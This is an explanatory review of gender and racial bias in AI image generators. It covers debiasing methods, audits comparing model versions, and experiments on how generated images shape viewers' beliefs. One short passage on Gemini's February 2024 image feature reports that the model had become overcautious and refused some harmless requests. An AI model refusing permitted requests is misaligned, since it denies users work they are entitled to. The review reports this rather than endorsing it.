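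*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) comes closer to the feared feedback loop by repeatedly retraining a diffusion model on its own images. The gender mix shifted over the rounds, even though the captions in the first round of retraining didn't mention gender. But in the example the paper shows, the shift was towards women, and the colours also became more saturated. Repeated training can evidently change who appears in the images without strengthening the original stereotype.

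The evidence from language models is more concerning. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that language models retrained on their own output developed wider gaps between demographic groups well before the usual measures of quality declined. If image generators behave the same way, a developer who checks only image quality could miss the widening gaps.

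## Have corrections and newer versions reduced the stereotypes?

Some corrections have worked well in tests, especially those that tell the generator which gender or race to draw. Newer versions have a poorer record. Two audits found that Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, drew a more lopsided mix of people than version 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a later version, did better, but mainly on jobs that women dominate.

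Developers can try to reduce stereotypes by changing the training images, the prompt, the denoising steps or the finished model's weights. OpenAI has publicly tried changing the training images and the prompt, and researchers have tried the other two methods on Stable Diffusion.

### Restoring what the filters removed

OpenAI's earliest correction addressed a skew that the company had caused by filtering violent and sexual pictures out of its training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men.

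The filters had removed images of women more often than images of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less frequent. The researchers suspected that web images show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased too.

These percentages look too small to explain the results for chief executives. If both words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of the mentions after filtering. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than others, or the generator magnified a small change.

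The researchers' remedy was to give the remaining images different weights in training. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of what remains is cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, the researchers trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and set

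weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After reweighting, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency, and the model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's.

This correction only undoes the filters' effect. The researchers regarded bias in the original data as a separate and harder problem, so even with perfect reweighting, the model would still draw more male chief executives than female ones. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to keep more pictures of women in the training data, but it published no counts from before and after the change.

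### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting changes the text a model receives without changing the model. For example, a program might turn "a firefighter" into "a Black woman working as a firefighter". Seshadri and colleagues found that generators usually follow such words, so whom the model shows by default hardly matters. The mix of people in the images then depends on how the program chooses the words it adds.

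OpenAI probably used this method for the DALL-E 2 change it announced on 18 July 2022 (date from ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*). The technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population, a different target from an even split or the American workforce. But the company never explained the mechanism, and audits that used its API the following year found little sign of it.

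OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3. In an early trial, its pictures of people tended to show someone white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning the instructions ChatGPT follows when rewriting a request, so that the new prompts would describe more varied people. When a user asked for "A portrait of a veterinarian", for example, ChatGPT wrote several more detailed descriptions and passed them to the image generator.

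OpenAI also tested a second rewriting step, in which another language model revised ChatGPT's prompt. The scores below measure how well the rewritten prompts met the company's own guidelines, and are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Second rewriting step | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

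OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions but without the second step, citing speed, performance and user experience. This setup scored 64.0, achieving about a fifth of the improvement available in the test. The test scored prompts, so its results don't measure how much the pictures changed.

Rewriting prompts also created new errors. When one request described tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes, the rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd. In another example, adding "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man reading a newspaper also changed the park behind him. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change what the user meant and carry biases of its own.

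AlDahoul and colleagues built a simpler version for SDXL. They had GPT-4 check whether a prompt mentioned a profession, a gender, and a country, nationality, race or ethnicity. If the user had left out race or gender, the program filled it in at random. They report that this drastically reduced racial and gender skew.

### Gemini's historical pictures

A rewriting program also has to detect when a mixed set of people would be wrong. The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2024, a few weeks after Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in uniform. Requests for America's founding fathers and for popes produced similar results.

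Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. He wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a range, but that the tuning had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning changed the prompt, the model or both.

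In late August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again, starting with paying users and using a newer model, Imagen 3. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and pictures of children.

Later Google models showed very little racial variety in the audits by Balestrio and by Mucher and colleagues. These are different models from the one behind the 2024 feature, and the audits may have bypassed any correction in the chatbot itself, so the results don't establish that Google overreacted to the episode.

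The rule that AlDahoul and colleagues gave GPT-4 shows why exceptions are difficult. The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" includes a nationality, so the program would not assign a race. "A pope in 1500" includes a profession but no country or ethnicity, so the rule, read literally, would assign the pope a random race. A better rule would require historical knowledge, which language models have but must be instructed to use.

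### OpenAI's tests for both errors

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o's image generation, released in March 2025, gives figures for both too little variety where the prompt leaves a person's identity open and too much where history determines it. The prompts for images of one person included "a happy person" and "a doctor", and OpenAI generated 20 images for each prompt. The table compares the results with those for DALL-E 3.

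| Pictures of one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The change in race is large, but the change in gender is modest. More than half of the prompts still gave 20 people of the same gender. A prompt that produced women 10% of the time would give 20 people of the same gender only about 12% of the time, so many of these prompts must be more skewed than 10% women.

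The last two rows can make a generator look more varied than it is. A prompt that produces 19 white people and one Black person counts as producing more than one race, just like a prompt that produces ten of each. OpenAI also reported entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and for race it rose from 0.13 to 0.36. This is a clear improvement, but most prompts are still far from an even mix.

OpenAI concluded that the new model showed less bias on all its measures. That is true of the measures it used for the comparison, but the share of East Asian people fell, and it also fell in pictures of groups, from 13% to 4%. A single diversity score can rise even when one group's share falls sharply.

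In the DALL-E 3 column, 86% of the people are men, even though the early trial had found mostly young white women. Different prompts may explain this. The trial counted people in pictures that users had requested for their own purposes, and those requests probably mentioned doctors less often than an evaluation's prompts do.

OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3 so that they described more varied people, and a note in the 2025 document indicates that the test ran through a chat model. Even so, 90% of the people in the images were white and 0% were Black, after rounding. Either the rewriting did little to diversify the results for prompts like these, or OpenAI had weakened it by then.

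OpenAI tested for the opposite error with prompts such as "The founding fathers" and counted how often the people shown matched expectations. They matched 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. So GPT-4o made fewer historical mistakes while also drawing a wider range of people in general, which is evidence that the two goals are compatible. OpenAI wants the model to comply if a user asks for something historically inaccurate.

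These figures don't show what caused the improvement. GPT-4o's image generator works differently from DALL-E 3 and was trained differently, and OpenAI didn't test the effect of any single correction. The company planned to add more diverse examples to later training.

OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its newest generator. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives detailed results for several categories, including sexual, hateful and violent images, but none for the gender or race of people in ordinary images. The hate category covers prompts written to produce forbidden images, so a generator could score perfectly in it and still draw every judge as a man.

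### When users add the words

Users can try to correct a picture by describing the person they want, but this did not work reliably in early Stable Diffusion. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding "from diverse cultures" to a prompt gave more varied software developers and flight attendants but left the "terrorist" faces unchanged, and that a request for an African man's mansion produced a hut.

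Newer versions follow such requests better. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, repeated the house test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, using the prompt "a photo of an African and his fancy house". The first two still drew poor houses. XL could draw well-dressed men in front of elegant houses, including when the prompt specified a Congolese or Zimbabwean man, but not an Ethiopian man. The researchers judged these pictures by eye, so the test gives no success rate.

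When the prompt left out "fancy", all three versions still showed poverty, so better prompt-following helps only users who know which words to add.

Describing one person in a prompt can also change how others in the image look. OpenAI asked DALL-E 3 for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt called the man Asian, the woman tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't specify her race. Calling him African did not have the same effect.

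### Steering and retraining the model

Researchers have tried to build the correction into the generator so that users needn't repeat it. Fair Diffusion, which Felix Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts during denoising. According to AlDahoul and colleagues, it adds a fairness term to the guidance formula, based on an extra instruction from the user. To get equal numbers of male and female firefighters, for instance, a program could push a random half of the images towards "woman" and the rest towards "man". The push would probably have to start early, since gender becomes recognisable in the first fifth of the denoising steps or sooner.

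Fair Diffusion needs no new training data or retraining, but somebody must decide which prompts need an instruction. Friedrich and colleagues tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the gender of people in different professions. They didn't examine race.

Another method, ITI-GEN, uses example photographs to learn an artificial "word" for each category, such as male or female, and adds these words to the prompt in turn. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained it on six races and two genders. In 1,200 pictures of "a person", it produced equal numbers of men and women and a nearly equal racial mix, apart from too few Latino people. But it couldn't balance the pictures for more complicated prompts, such as "a person with green hair and eyeglasses".

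Their own solution, SDXL-Inc, changes the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. Generate pictures of 21 professions with SDXL, naming one of six races and one of two genders in each prompt. This gives 12 collections, one for each combination.
2. Remove the race and gender from the captions, so that a picture of an Indian woman working as a pilot has a caption that mentions only a pilot.
3. Train a small set of additional weights on each collection. One set learns to draw an Indian woman whenever the prompt names a job, another learns to draw a white man, and so on.
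4. For each new picture, choose one of the 12 sets at random, in whatever proportions the user wants.

The researchers chose equal proportions for their test and generated 10,000 pictures per job. The training had not covered accountants, firefighters or janitors.

| Job | Women, SDXL | Women, SDXL-Inc | Black people, SDXL | Black people, SDXL-Inc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 9% | 50% | 3% | 16% |
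| Doctor | 5% | 50% | 6% | 17% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Janitor | 0% | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| Cleaner | 10% | 49% | 54% | 16% |

The design almost guarantees the near-perfect balance. Half the sets of weights were trained to draw women, so choosing a set at random should produce women half the time. The test mainly shows that each set reliably draws what it was trained to draw, including for professions and traits that were not in its training.

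The racial figures clearly depart from the target in one respect. The classifier labeled about 28% of the accountants Middle Eastern and 6% Latino, when each group should have made up 17%. Together the two groups made up 34%, almost exactly their combined target. Most likely, either the pictures were in the right proportions and the classifier mistook many Latino faces for Middle Eastern ones, or the model draws the two groups too much alike. Human viewers also confuse these groups.

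SDXL-Inc was trained on images generated by SDXL, so its picture of a Middle Eastern man can still be SDXL's stereotype of one. The researchers also don't describe any way for SDXL-Inc to detect a historical prompt. If a user asked for the founding fathers, it would presumably use one of the 12 sets as usual and repeat Gemini's mistake.

These methods also require access to the model's internals. Users of a commercial website can't add a guidance term or swap the weights, so the company would have to make these changes.

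### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Shesh Narayan Gupta and Nik Bear Brown asked in September 2026 whether ordinary updates reduce the skew. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* they tested four versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium. They chose ten jobs that men have historically dominated and ten that women have, and put each into five prompts:

- "a photo of a…"
- "a professional photograph of a… at work"
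- "a realistic image of a… in a workplace setting"
- "a person working as a…"
- "a headshot of a…"

Each prompt produced 20 images, for a total of 100 per job and version and 8,000 overall. DeepFace labelled the gender and race of the people pictured. The table shows the results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other averages in the paper.

| | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
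| Men, all jobs | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Men, male-dominated jobs | about 94% | about 96% | about 97% | about 95% |
| Men, female-dominated jobs | about 60% | about 59% | 65.5% | 45.2% |
| Average distance from an even split, in points | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| White people | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 generate nearly the same share of men. XL is somewhat worse, and 3 Medium is clearly better than XL, but the improvement comes almost entirely from female-dominated jobs. The four versions hardly differ for engineers, judges, surgeons and the other male-dominated jobs.

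Teachers and social workers account for about a third of 3 Medium's improvement over XL in female-dominated jobs. Men made up 76% to 83% of the teachers and 71% to 80% of the social workers in the first three versions, but 45% of both in 3 Medium. Women were the majority in seven of the ten female-dominated jobs in 3 Medium, compared with two to four in the earlier versions.

Whether Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on 1.5 depends on the baseline. Compared with their share of the workforce, women were underrepresented by an average of 20.4 percentage points, down from 27.1. The average distance from an even split between men and women stayed almost the same, because a job that switches from mostly men to mostly women can be just as far from even.

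The stereotype of pilots as men seemed to get stronger, from between 80% and 88% men in the earlier versions to 98% in 3 Medium. This increase may be an artifact of the audit, because over 99% of XL's pilots were men in the pictures that AlDahoul and colleagues generated, so XL evidently had the same stereotype under a different prompt. More surprisingly, both audits found that XL draws most teachers as men. AlDahoul and colleagues, who used their own classifier, found a share of 65%.

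### How far to trust the trend

The main reason for caution is DeepFace's errors. Doh and colleagues' test showed that it recognises women more often in pictures from newer models, which can look like progress. The test covered version 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, a close relative of 3 Medium. If the same error rates applied here and DeepFace labelled every man correctly, the true share of women would be about 44% in version 2.1 and 39% in 3 Medium, a decline instead of an improvement. Gupta and Brown's check of 50 images makes errors that large unlikely, but a moderate change in DeepFace's accuracy could still produce the measured difference between the two versions, which is only about seven points.

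The settings may also have put XL at a disadvantage. Gupta and Brown generated all the Stable Diffusion pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, whereas AlDahoul and colleagues ran XL at 1,024 by 1,024, the resolution it was designed for. Gupta and Brown also used a guidance scale of 7.5 for every version, while AlDahoul and colleagues used 5 for XL. Stronger guidance tends to exaggerate a skew, so some of XL's four extra points could come from the higher scale. The same setting can have different effects in different models, so using it for every version may not make the comparison fair.

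The statistical tests also slightly overstate the certainty of the results because they treat all 8,000 images as independent, although Gupta and Brown used the same 20 random seeds throughout. This matters most for the small difference between 1.5 and XL.

The rise in the share of white people, from 56.7% to 62.0%, is too large to be due to chance. It could still reflect a change in how DeepFace classifies the newer pictures, since its race labels are less reliable than its gender labels. Across the four versions, white people made up 68.8% of the judges and 46.8% of the social workers. The share of Asian people fell from 18.0% in version 1.5 to 13.3% in XL, then rose to 15.2%.

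Newer versions were also more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the share of men across the five prompts rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and to 13.3 in 3 Medium. Because the images for most jobs mostly show one gender, chance alone would make batches of 20 vary by roughly 7 or 8 points on average. After allowing for chance, the effect of wording was very roughly 6 points in version 1.5 and 11 in 3 Medium.

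So the increase is probably real. One possible reason is that newer models follow the whole prompt more closely, including incidental words such as "headshot" and "workplace". Single-prompt audits are therefore becoming less informative as the models improve.

Gupta and Brown also compared the four versions with OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on five jobs, using 20 images per job and one prompt.

| Job | Men, four Stable Diffusion versions | Men, GPT Image 1 |
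|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 97–100% | 80% |
| Construction worker | 97–100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 94–100% | 70% |
| Cleaner | 80–92% | 65% |
| Nurse | 35–42% | 35% |

OpenAI's model looks somewhat more balanced, but the comparison favours it. Gupta and Brown describe these as the five jobs on which Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, and almost any other model would look better on a list chosen that way. (They give an overall figure of 68.5% men for GPT Image 1, which 100 images can't produce. The figures for the five jobs average 70%.)

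The choice of jobs can reverse the ranking of the Stable Diffusion versions. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated images with the highest share of men for these five jobs, about 87%, but the lowest share across all 20 jobs.

### Other comparisons across versions

Wu and colleagues provide a good check on the first half of the trend because they labelled their images more carefully. They generated 50 images for each of ten occupations and ten traits with versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Two gender classifiers labelled every image, and two people examined the images where the classifiers disagreed.

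Across the ten occupations, the average distance from an even split between men and women rose from 41.7 percentage points in version 1.5 to 45.6 in 2.1 and 49.0 in XL, just below the maximum of 50. XL showed only men or only women in eight of the ten. The share of men among cooks rose from 55% to 72% and then to 100%. All three versions drew only female nurses, which makes it even more likely that the male nurses in Gupta and Brown's audit came from DeepFace's errors.

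Both studies, using different classifiers and wordings, found that gender skew grew from 1.5 to XL. Luccioni and colleagues had also found version 2 less varied than 1.4. The evidence that Stable Diffusion got worse up to 2023 is therefore stronger than the evidence that 3 Medium improved, which comes from one audit that used DeepFace.

The racial stereotypes changed more unpredictably. The table shows the largest group for four of the traits.

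| Prompt | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | Black, 47% | Black, 57% | Asian, 71% |
| Illegal person | Latino, 90% | Black, 63% | Asian, 67% |
| Terrorist | Middle Eastern, 82% | Middle Eastern, 67% | Middle Eastern, 67% |
| Thug | Black, 98% | Black, 80% | Black, 86% |

In every version, at most about 2% of the poor people pictured were white. Wu and colleagues suspect that XL's training data included many new stereotyped pictures of Asian people. They also found that the share of Asian people rose in some low-paid jobs. Among taxi drivers, it went from 21% in version 1.5 to 68% in XL.

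But this shift may depend on the prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues also used XL, and most of the "poor" people in their images were Black. The race labels are also uncertain, since the two race classifiers agreed on only 56% of the images and people had to help settle the rest. The safest conclusion is that updates can move a negative stereotype from one group to another without removing it. Such a move would barely change an average score for racial balance, which improved slightly between 1.5 and XL for these ten traits.

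When Wu and colleagues used prompts likely to produce sexual or other unsafe images, the share of unsafe images fell over the same three versions, from 20.9% to 14.4% and then to 11.3%. Stability AI had filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.1, and the researchers think it did something similar for XL. The company has not publicly described a comparable effort on gender, and the gender skew grew.

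A much larger study seems at first to contradict these findings. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose models were becoming less biased, while models tuned for art and animation were becoming more biased.

But that study defines "bias" differently. The researchers asked each model for three pictures each of 100 random objects and measured three things: whether the same unrequested objects kept appearing, whether the pictures added things the prompt hadn't mentioned or left out things it had, and whether a classifier could recognise the requested object. A model scores worse if it draws an apple on a tree when the user asked only for an apple. The researchers didn't count women or Black people, so a model could improve on all three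 measures and still draw every engineer as a man.

Progress was uneven even on this measure, where lower scores are better. Stable Diffusion's score fell from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in 2.1, rose to −1.45 in XL, and fell to −1.94 in 3.5 Medium. The resemblance to Gupta and Brown's results is probably a coincidence, since drawing apples accurately has no obvious connection with drawing female judges.

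People also keep using old versions after better ones appear, which Gupta and Brown call a "deployment gap." XL was the most skewed of the four versions in their audit and is also one of the most widely used. The popularity scores that Vice and colleagues calculated from likes and recent downloads support this, with XL at 11.1, version 1.4 at 10.8 and the newer 3.5 Large at 9.2.

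## Do such images affect people, and what should a generator show?

Generated images can change what people believe about a job, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that they make people more prejudiced in general, or that the effects last. People disagree about what a generator should show instead, since even images that match the workforce would include very few Black lawyers.

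Most audits assume that skewed images do harm, and they often support this with older psychology research. Mucher and colleagues, for example, cite stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their group. A few experiments have tested the effects of generated images directly.

### Experiments with generated images

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used Stable Diffusion's pictures of a financial manager, 85% of which showed white men. Their 100 participants first saw 100 sets of six photographs, each with a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black). From each set, they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some participants then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control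 group saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the task.

Among people who had seen the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the control group, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 13 points. The effect is 0.46 in Cohen's d, which divides a difference between groups by the typical spread among people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

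The new answers were probably less accurate, too. According to a figure Glickman and Sharot cite, 44.3% of US financial managers are men, so a white woman would have been a better guess than a white man. But participants had just seen pictures of "financial managers" when they answered, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment didn't test how long the effect lasts.

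Participants in the survey experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* estimated percentages instead. Each saw six images, answered questions about each image, and then made an estimate. For each estimation question, another 135 people answered without seeing any images. The table shows how the estimates of people who saw images differed from those of people who didn't.

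| Estimate | After six stereotyped images | After six more varied images |
|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | No significant difference | Lower |
| Men among US accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Higher | Lower |

Some participants learned that AI had made the images, and others were told that an artist had. This made no significant difference.

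The stereotyped sets for the gender question showed six men, which is a common result for some prompts. SDXL drew 91% of its accountants as men, so a user who asked it for six accountants would get six men more than half the time.

A lower estimate isn't always more accurate, although AlDahoul and colleagues describe every one as a reduction in bias. In the 2021 BLS table, 63% of chefs are white. Someone who would have guessed 65% but guesses 45% after seeing a varied set of images is further from the truth. The experiments show that people use the images as evidence about the world, but not that their attitudes towards any group changed.

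### A test of implicit bias

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, looked for a more general effect. Across three studies, 1,881 American adults tried what they believed was a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list, and each prompt brought up four images that SDXL had made earlier. Most participants saw 12 occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female, and the researchers controlled how many women and men appeared. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and DVDs.

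Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A positive score means that someone sorted faster when words like "genius" shared a key with male words than when they shared one with female words. The table gives the average scores, where 0 means no difference.

| Images shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
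| All four people fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The stereotyped images did not increase implicit bias. The margin of error for the fully stereotyped set rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 on the Cohen's d scale, so a single session probably has little effect on this measure. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants already associated brilliance with men, and that 48 pictures were too few to strengthen the association. (Mucher and colleagues cite this study as evidence that biased output increases implicit bias, which is the opposite of what it found for stereotyped images.)

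The images that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1 (d = 0.29). In Study 2, the score was significantly lower than among people who had taken only the test (d = 0.18), but not significantly lower than among people who had seen objects. In Study 3, the images did not lower the score. Sim and colleagues ran that study in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration, and wonder whether heavy news coverage of diversity programmes had made people stop paying attention.

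A simpler explanation is that the effect is very small or doesn't exist. The three comparisons with the people who saw objects give an average effect size (d) of about 0.11, which is compatible with zero. None of the images changed people's stated beliefs about men and brilliance either.

In the first two studies, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. The images might be the cause, but so might differences in who uses generators. For instance, men scored higher than women on most of the same measures, so the correlation could arise partly because more of the frequent users are men.

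These results don't necessarily conflict with the other two experiments. Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers and then asked about financial managers, and AlDahoul and colleagues also asked about the group shown in their images. Sim and colleagues tested whether pictures of physicists and nurses changed a general association between men and genius, which is much further removed from what the pictures showed.

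### Evidence from image search

Studies of search engines suggest that longer exposure might have a larger effect. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

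On average, people who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than people in either of the other groups, a small difference equal to 3% of the scale's length. The difference was much larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for pictures.

The picture group also scored 0.11 higher than the control group on an implicit test that links men with science, and a difference remained three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive because they were less stable than the ratings across two versions of the experiment. The difference between the picture and text groups wasn't statistically significant.

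Kay and colleagues had found something similar in 2015. *Representativeness and face-ism* reports that image search results in their experiment shifted people's estimates of an occupation's gender mix by about 7%.

Search images may affect hiring decisions too. In a series of experiments, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*) showed 395 people sets of images with either high or low gender inequality. Those who saw the more equal sets were more likely to choose a woman as a job candidate in hypothetical scenarios, according to the World Economic Forum (2022). Sim and colleagues report that stereotyped images didn't change people's thinking in this research either, which suggests that the more equal images produced much of the difference.

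### What nobody has tested

None of the experiments with generated images measured whom people hire or which careers they choose, and Sim and colleagues list hiring among the open questions. The participants were adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Glickman and Sharot worry that children might adopt a system's biases more readily, but they didn't test children. The experiments also didn't follow people who see generated images every day for months.

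Knowing about the bias might protect people from it, and Glickman and Sharot also propose studying this. After Ding and colleagues showed participants evidence that a generator was biased, participants trusted AI output less (Cohen's d = 0.59) and were less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally. It is still unknown whether people who trust the images less are also less influenced by them.

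### Four answers to a child who asks for a lawyer

Mucher and colleagues cite an American Bar Association figure that about 5% of US lawyers are Black. They imagine a third grader who asks her school's AI platform for "a lawyer" and gets a white man six times in a row. The table shows how often a set of six pictures would include at least one Black lawyer under each of three possible targets.

| Target | Black lawyers | Chance of at least one in six pictures |
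|---|---|---|
| The legal profession | 5% | 26% |
| The whole US workforce | 12.6% | 55% |
| Equal shares for five racial groups | 20% | 74% |

The argument for matching the profession's demographics is that people treat the images as information, so the images should be accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, although their task was to judge moving dots. But if the images matched the profession, the girl would have about a three in four chance of seeing no Black lawyer in six pictures. Mucher and colleagues argue that even accurate output can reinforce stereotypes and past exclusion. A child is also unlikely to know why there are so few Black lawyers, and can't learn the reason from the pictures.

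Matching the profession's real demographics wouldn't always increase diversity, either. In the audit by AlDahoul and colleagues, 21% of the lawyers SDXL generated were Black, four times the real share, so matching the profession would show the girl fewer Black lawyers.

Equal shares would give her a good chance of seeing a Black lawyer, and a company could use them in any country without looking up labour statistics. But they would give her a false idea of the profession, and might hide an inequality she would want to know about. The size of each share depends on how many groups the company recognises, and equal shares can reduce a minority's presence. With five groups, each would get 20%, but Black people held 22.1% of the jobs in the occupations with the most Black workers in the audit by Luccioni and colleagues. Applying equal shares to every prompt would also repeat the mistakes in Gemini's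 historical pictures.

A third view is that, to help change the situation, generators should show a larger share of an underrepresented group than exists today. Equal shares already do this for Black lawyers, but this view would raise a group's share only where it is underrepresented. It is hard to decide how much to raise the share. For Black lawyers, one reasonable limit is the Black share of the whole workforce, because that would be their share of the profession if Black workers were as likely as others to be lawyers.

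Experimental support for this view is limited. In Sim and colleagues' work, only images that contradicted the stereotype lowered implicit bias, but the effect disappeared in their third study, and they tested only gender.

The fourth option is to let the user decide, or to vary the people shown. SDXL-Inc lets users set the proportions, and Fair Diffusion takes instructions from them. This works well for a designer who knows what an advertisement needs, but less well for the third grader, who may not know there is a choice to make, though her school could make it for her.

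Varying the output requires choosing a target. A product that always included one Black lawyer in a set of four, for example, would have chosen a target of 25%. A product that asks the user also needs a default for everyone who skips the question.

Changing prompts to reduce stereotypes can also make the pictures less useful. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports that refining prompts for DALL-E, Midjourney and Stability AI's generator lowered its stereotype score by about 61% on average. Its user study found that the refined prompts could make images less relevant and a poorer fit for the context.

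Sim and colleagues asked participants in their third study to choose a policy for showing women and men in different professions:

| Policy | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Match the real proportions | 44% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men if that helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate the real differences | 1.3% |

No policy had majority support, and people might answer differently about race. The images women had seen also affected their answers. Those who had seen only images of objects mostly preferred the real proportions, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical images mostly preferred equal numbers. Men's preferences did not change significantly.

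Many existing generators make professions look more exclusive than they are, which is the least popular policy. People who disagree about what a generator should show can still agree that it shouldn't do this.

### Does "a lawyer" mean a typical lawyer?

Each of these targets makes sense only if the mix of people across many images matters. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that several earlier papers define gender bias similarly, as a tendency to show a particular gender when the prompt doesn't specify one.

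One objection is that a neutral prompt asks for a typical example, not a random sample. Someone who repeatedly asks an illustrator for a bird expects something like a sparrow each time, not an occasional penguin. Most American lawyers are white, so on this view a white lawyer is a reasonable answer every time, and the image isn't a claim about the rest of the profession.

This defence is fair for a single picture, which has to show somebody, but weaker for a series. If a job is 51% male, a generator that always draws the most common gender will never show a woman, and people who ask for six pictures usually want some variety. Race and gender also have nothing to do with what makes someone a lawyer, unlike wings, which help define a bird.

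Nor do generators reliably draw the most common kind of person. SDXL drew most teachers as men, although most American teachers are women.

The best reply to this objection comes from the experiments, in which people who saw six male accountants gave higher estimates of the share of men among accountants. Viewers treated the pictures as a sample, whatever the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The objection still matters for audits, because a gap between the images and the workforce doesn't by itself prove that a generator has misunderstood the prompt.

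### What a US public body may require

Mucher and colleagues see two constitutional risks if a school district that buys an image generator requires set racial proportions in its images. First, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional" in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, its 2023 decision on university admissions. Second, a public body that makes an AI company meet demographic targets might be forcing the company to express a message it otherwise wouldn't. Courts allow such compelled speech only if the requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is hard to prove.

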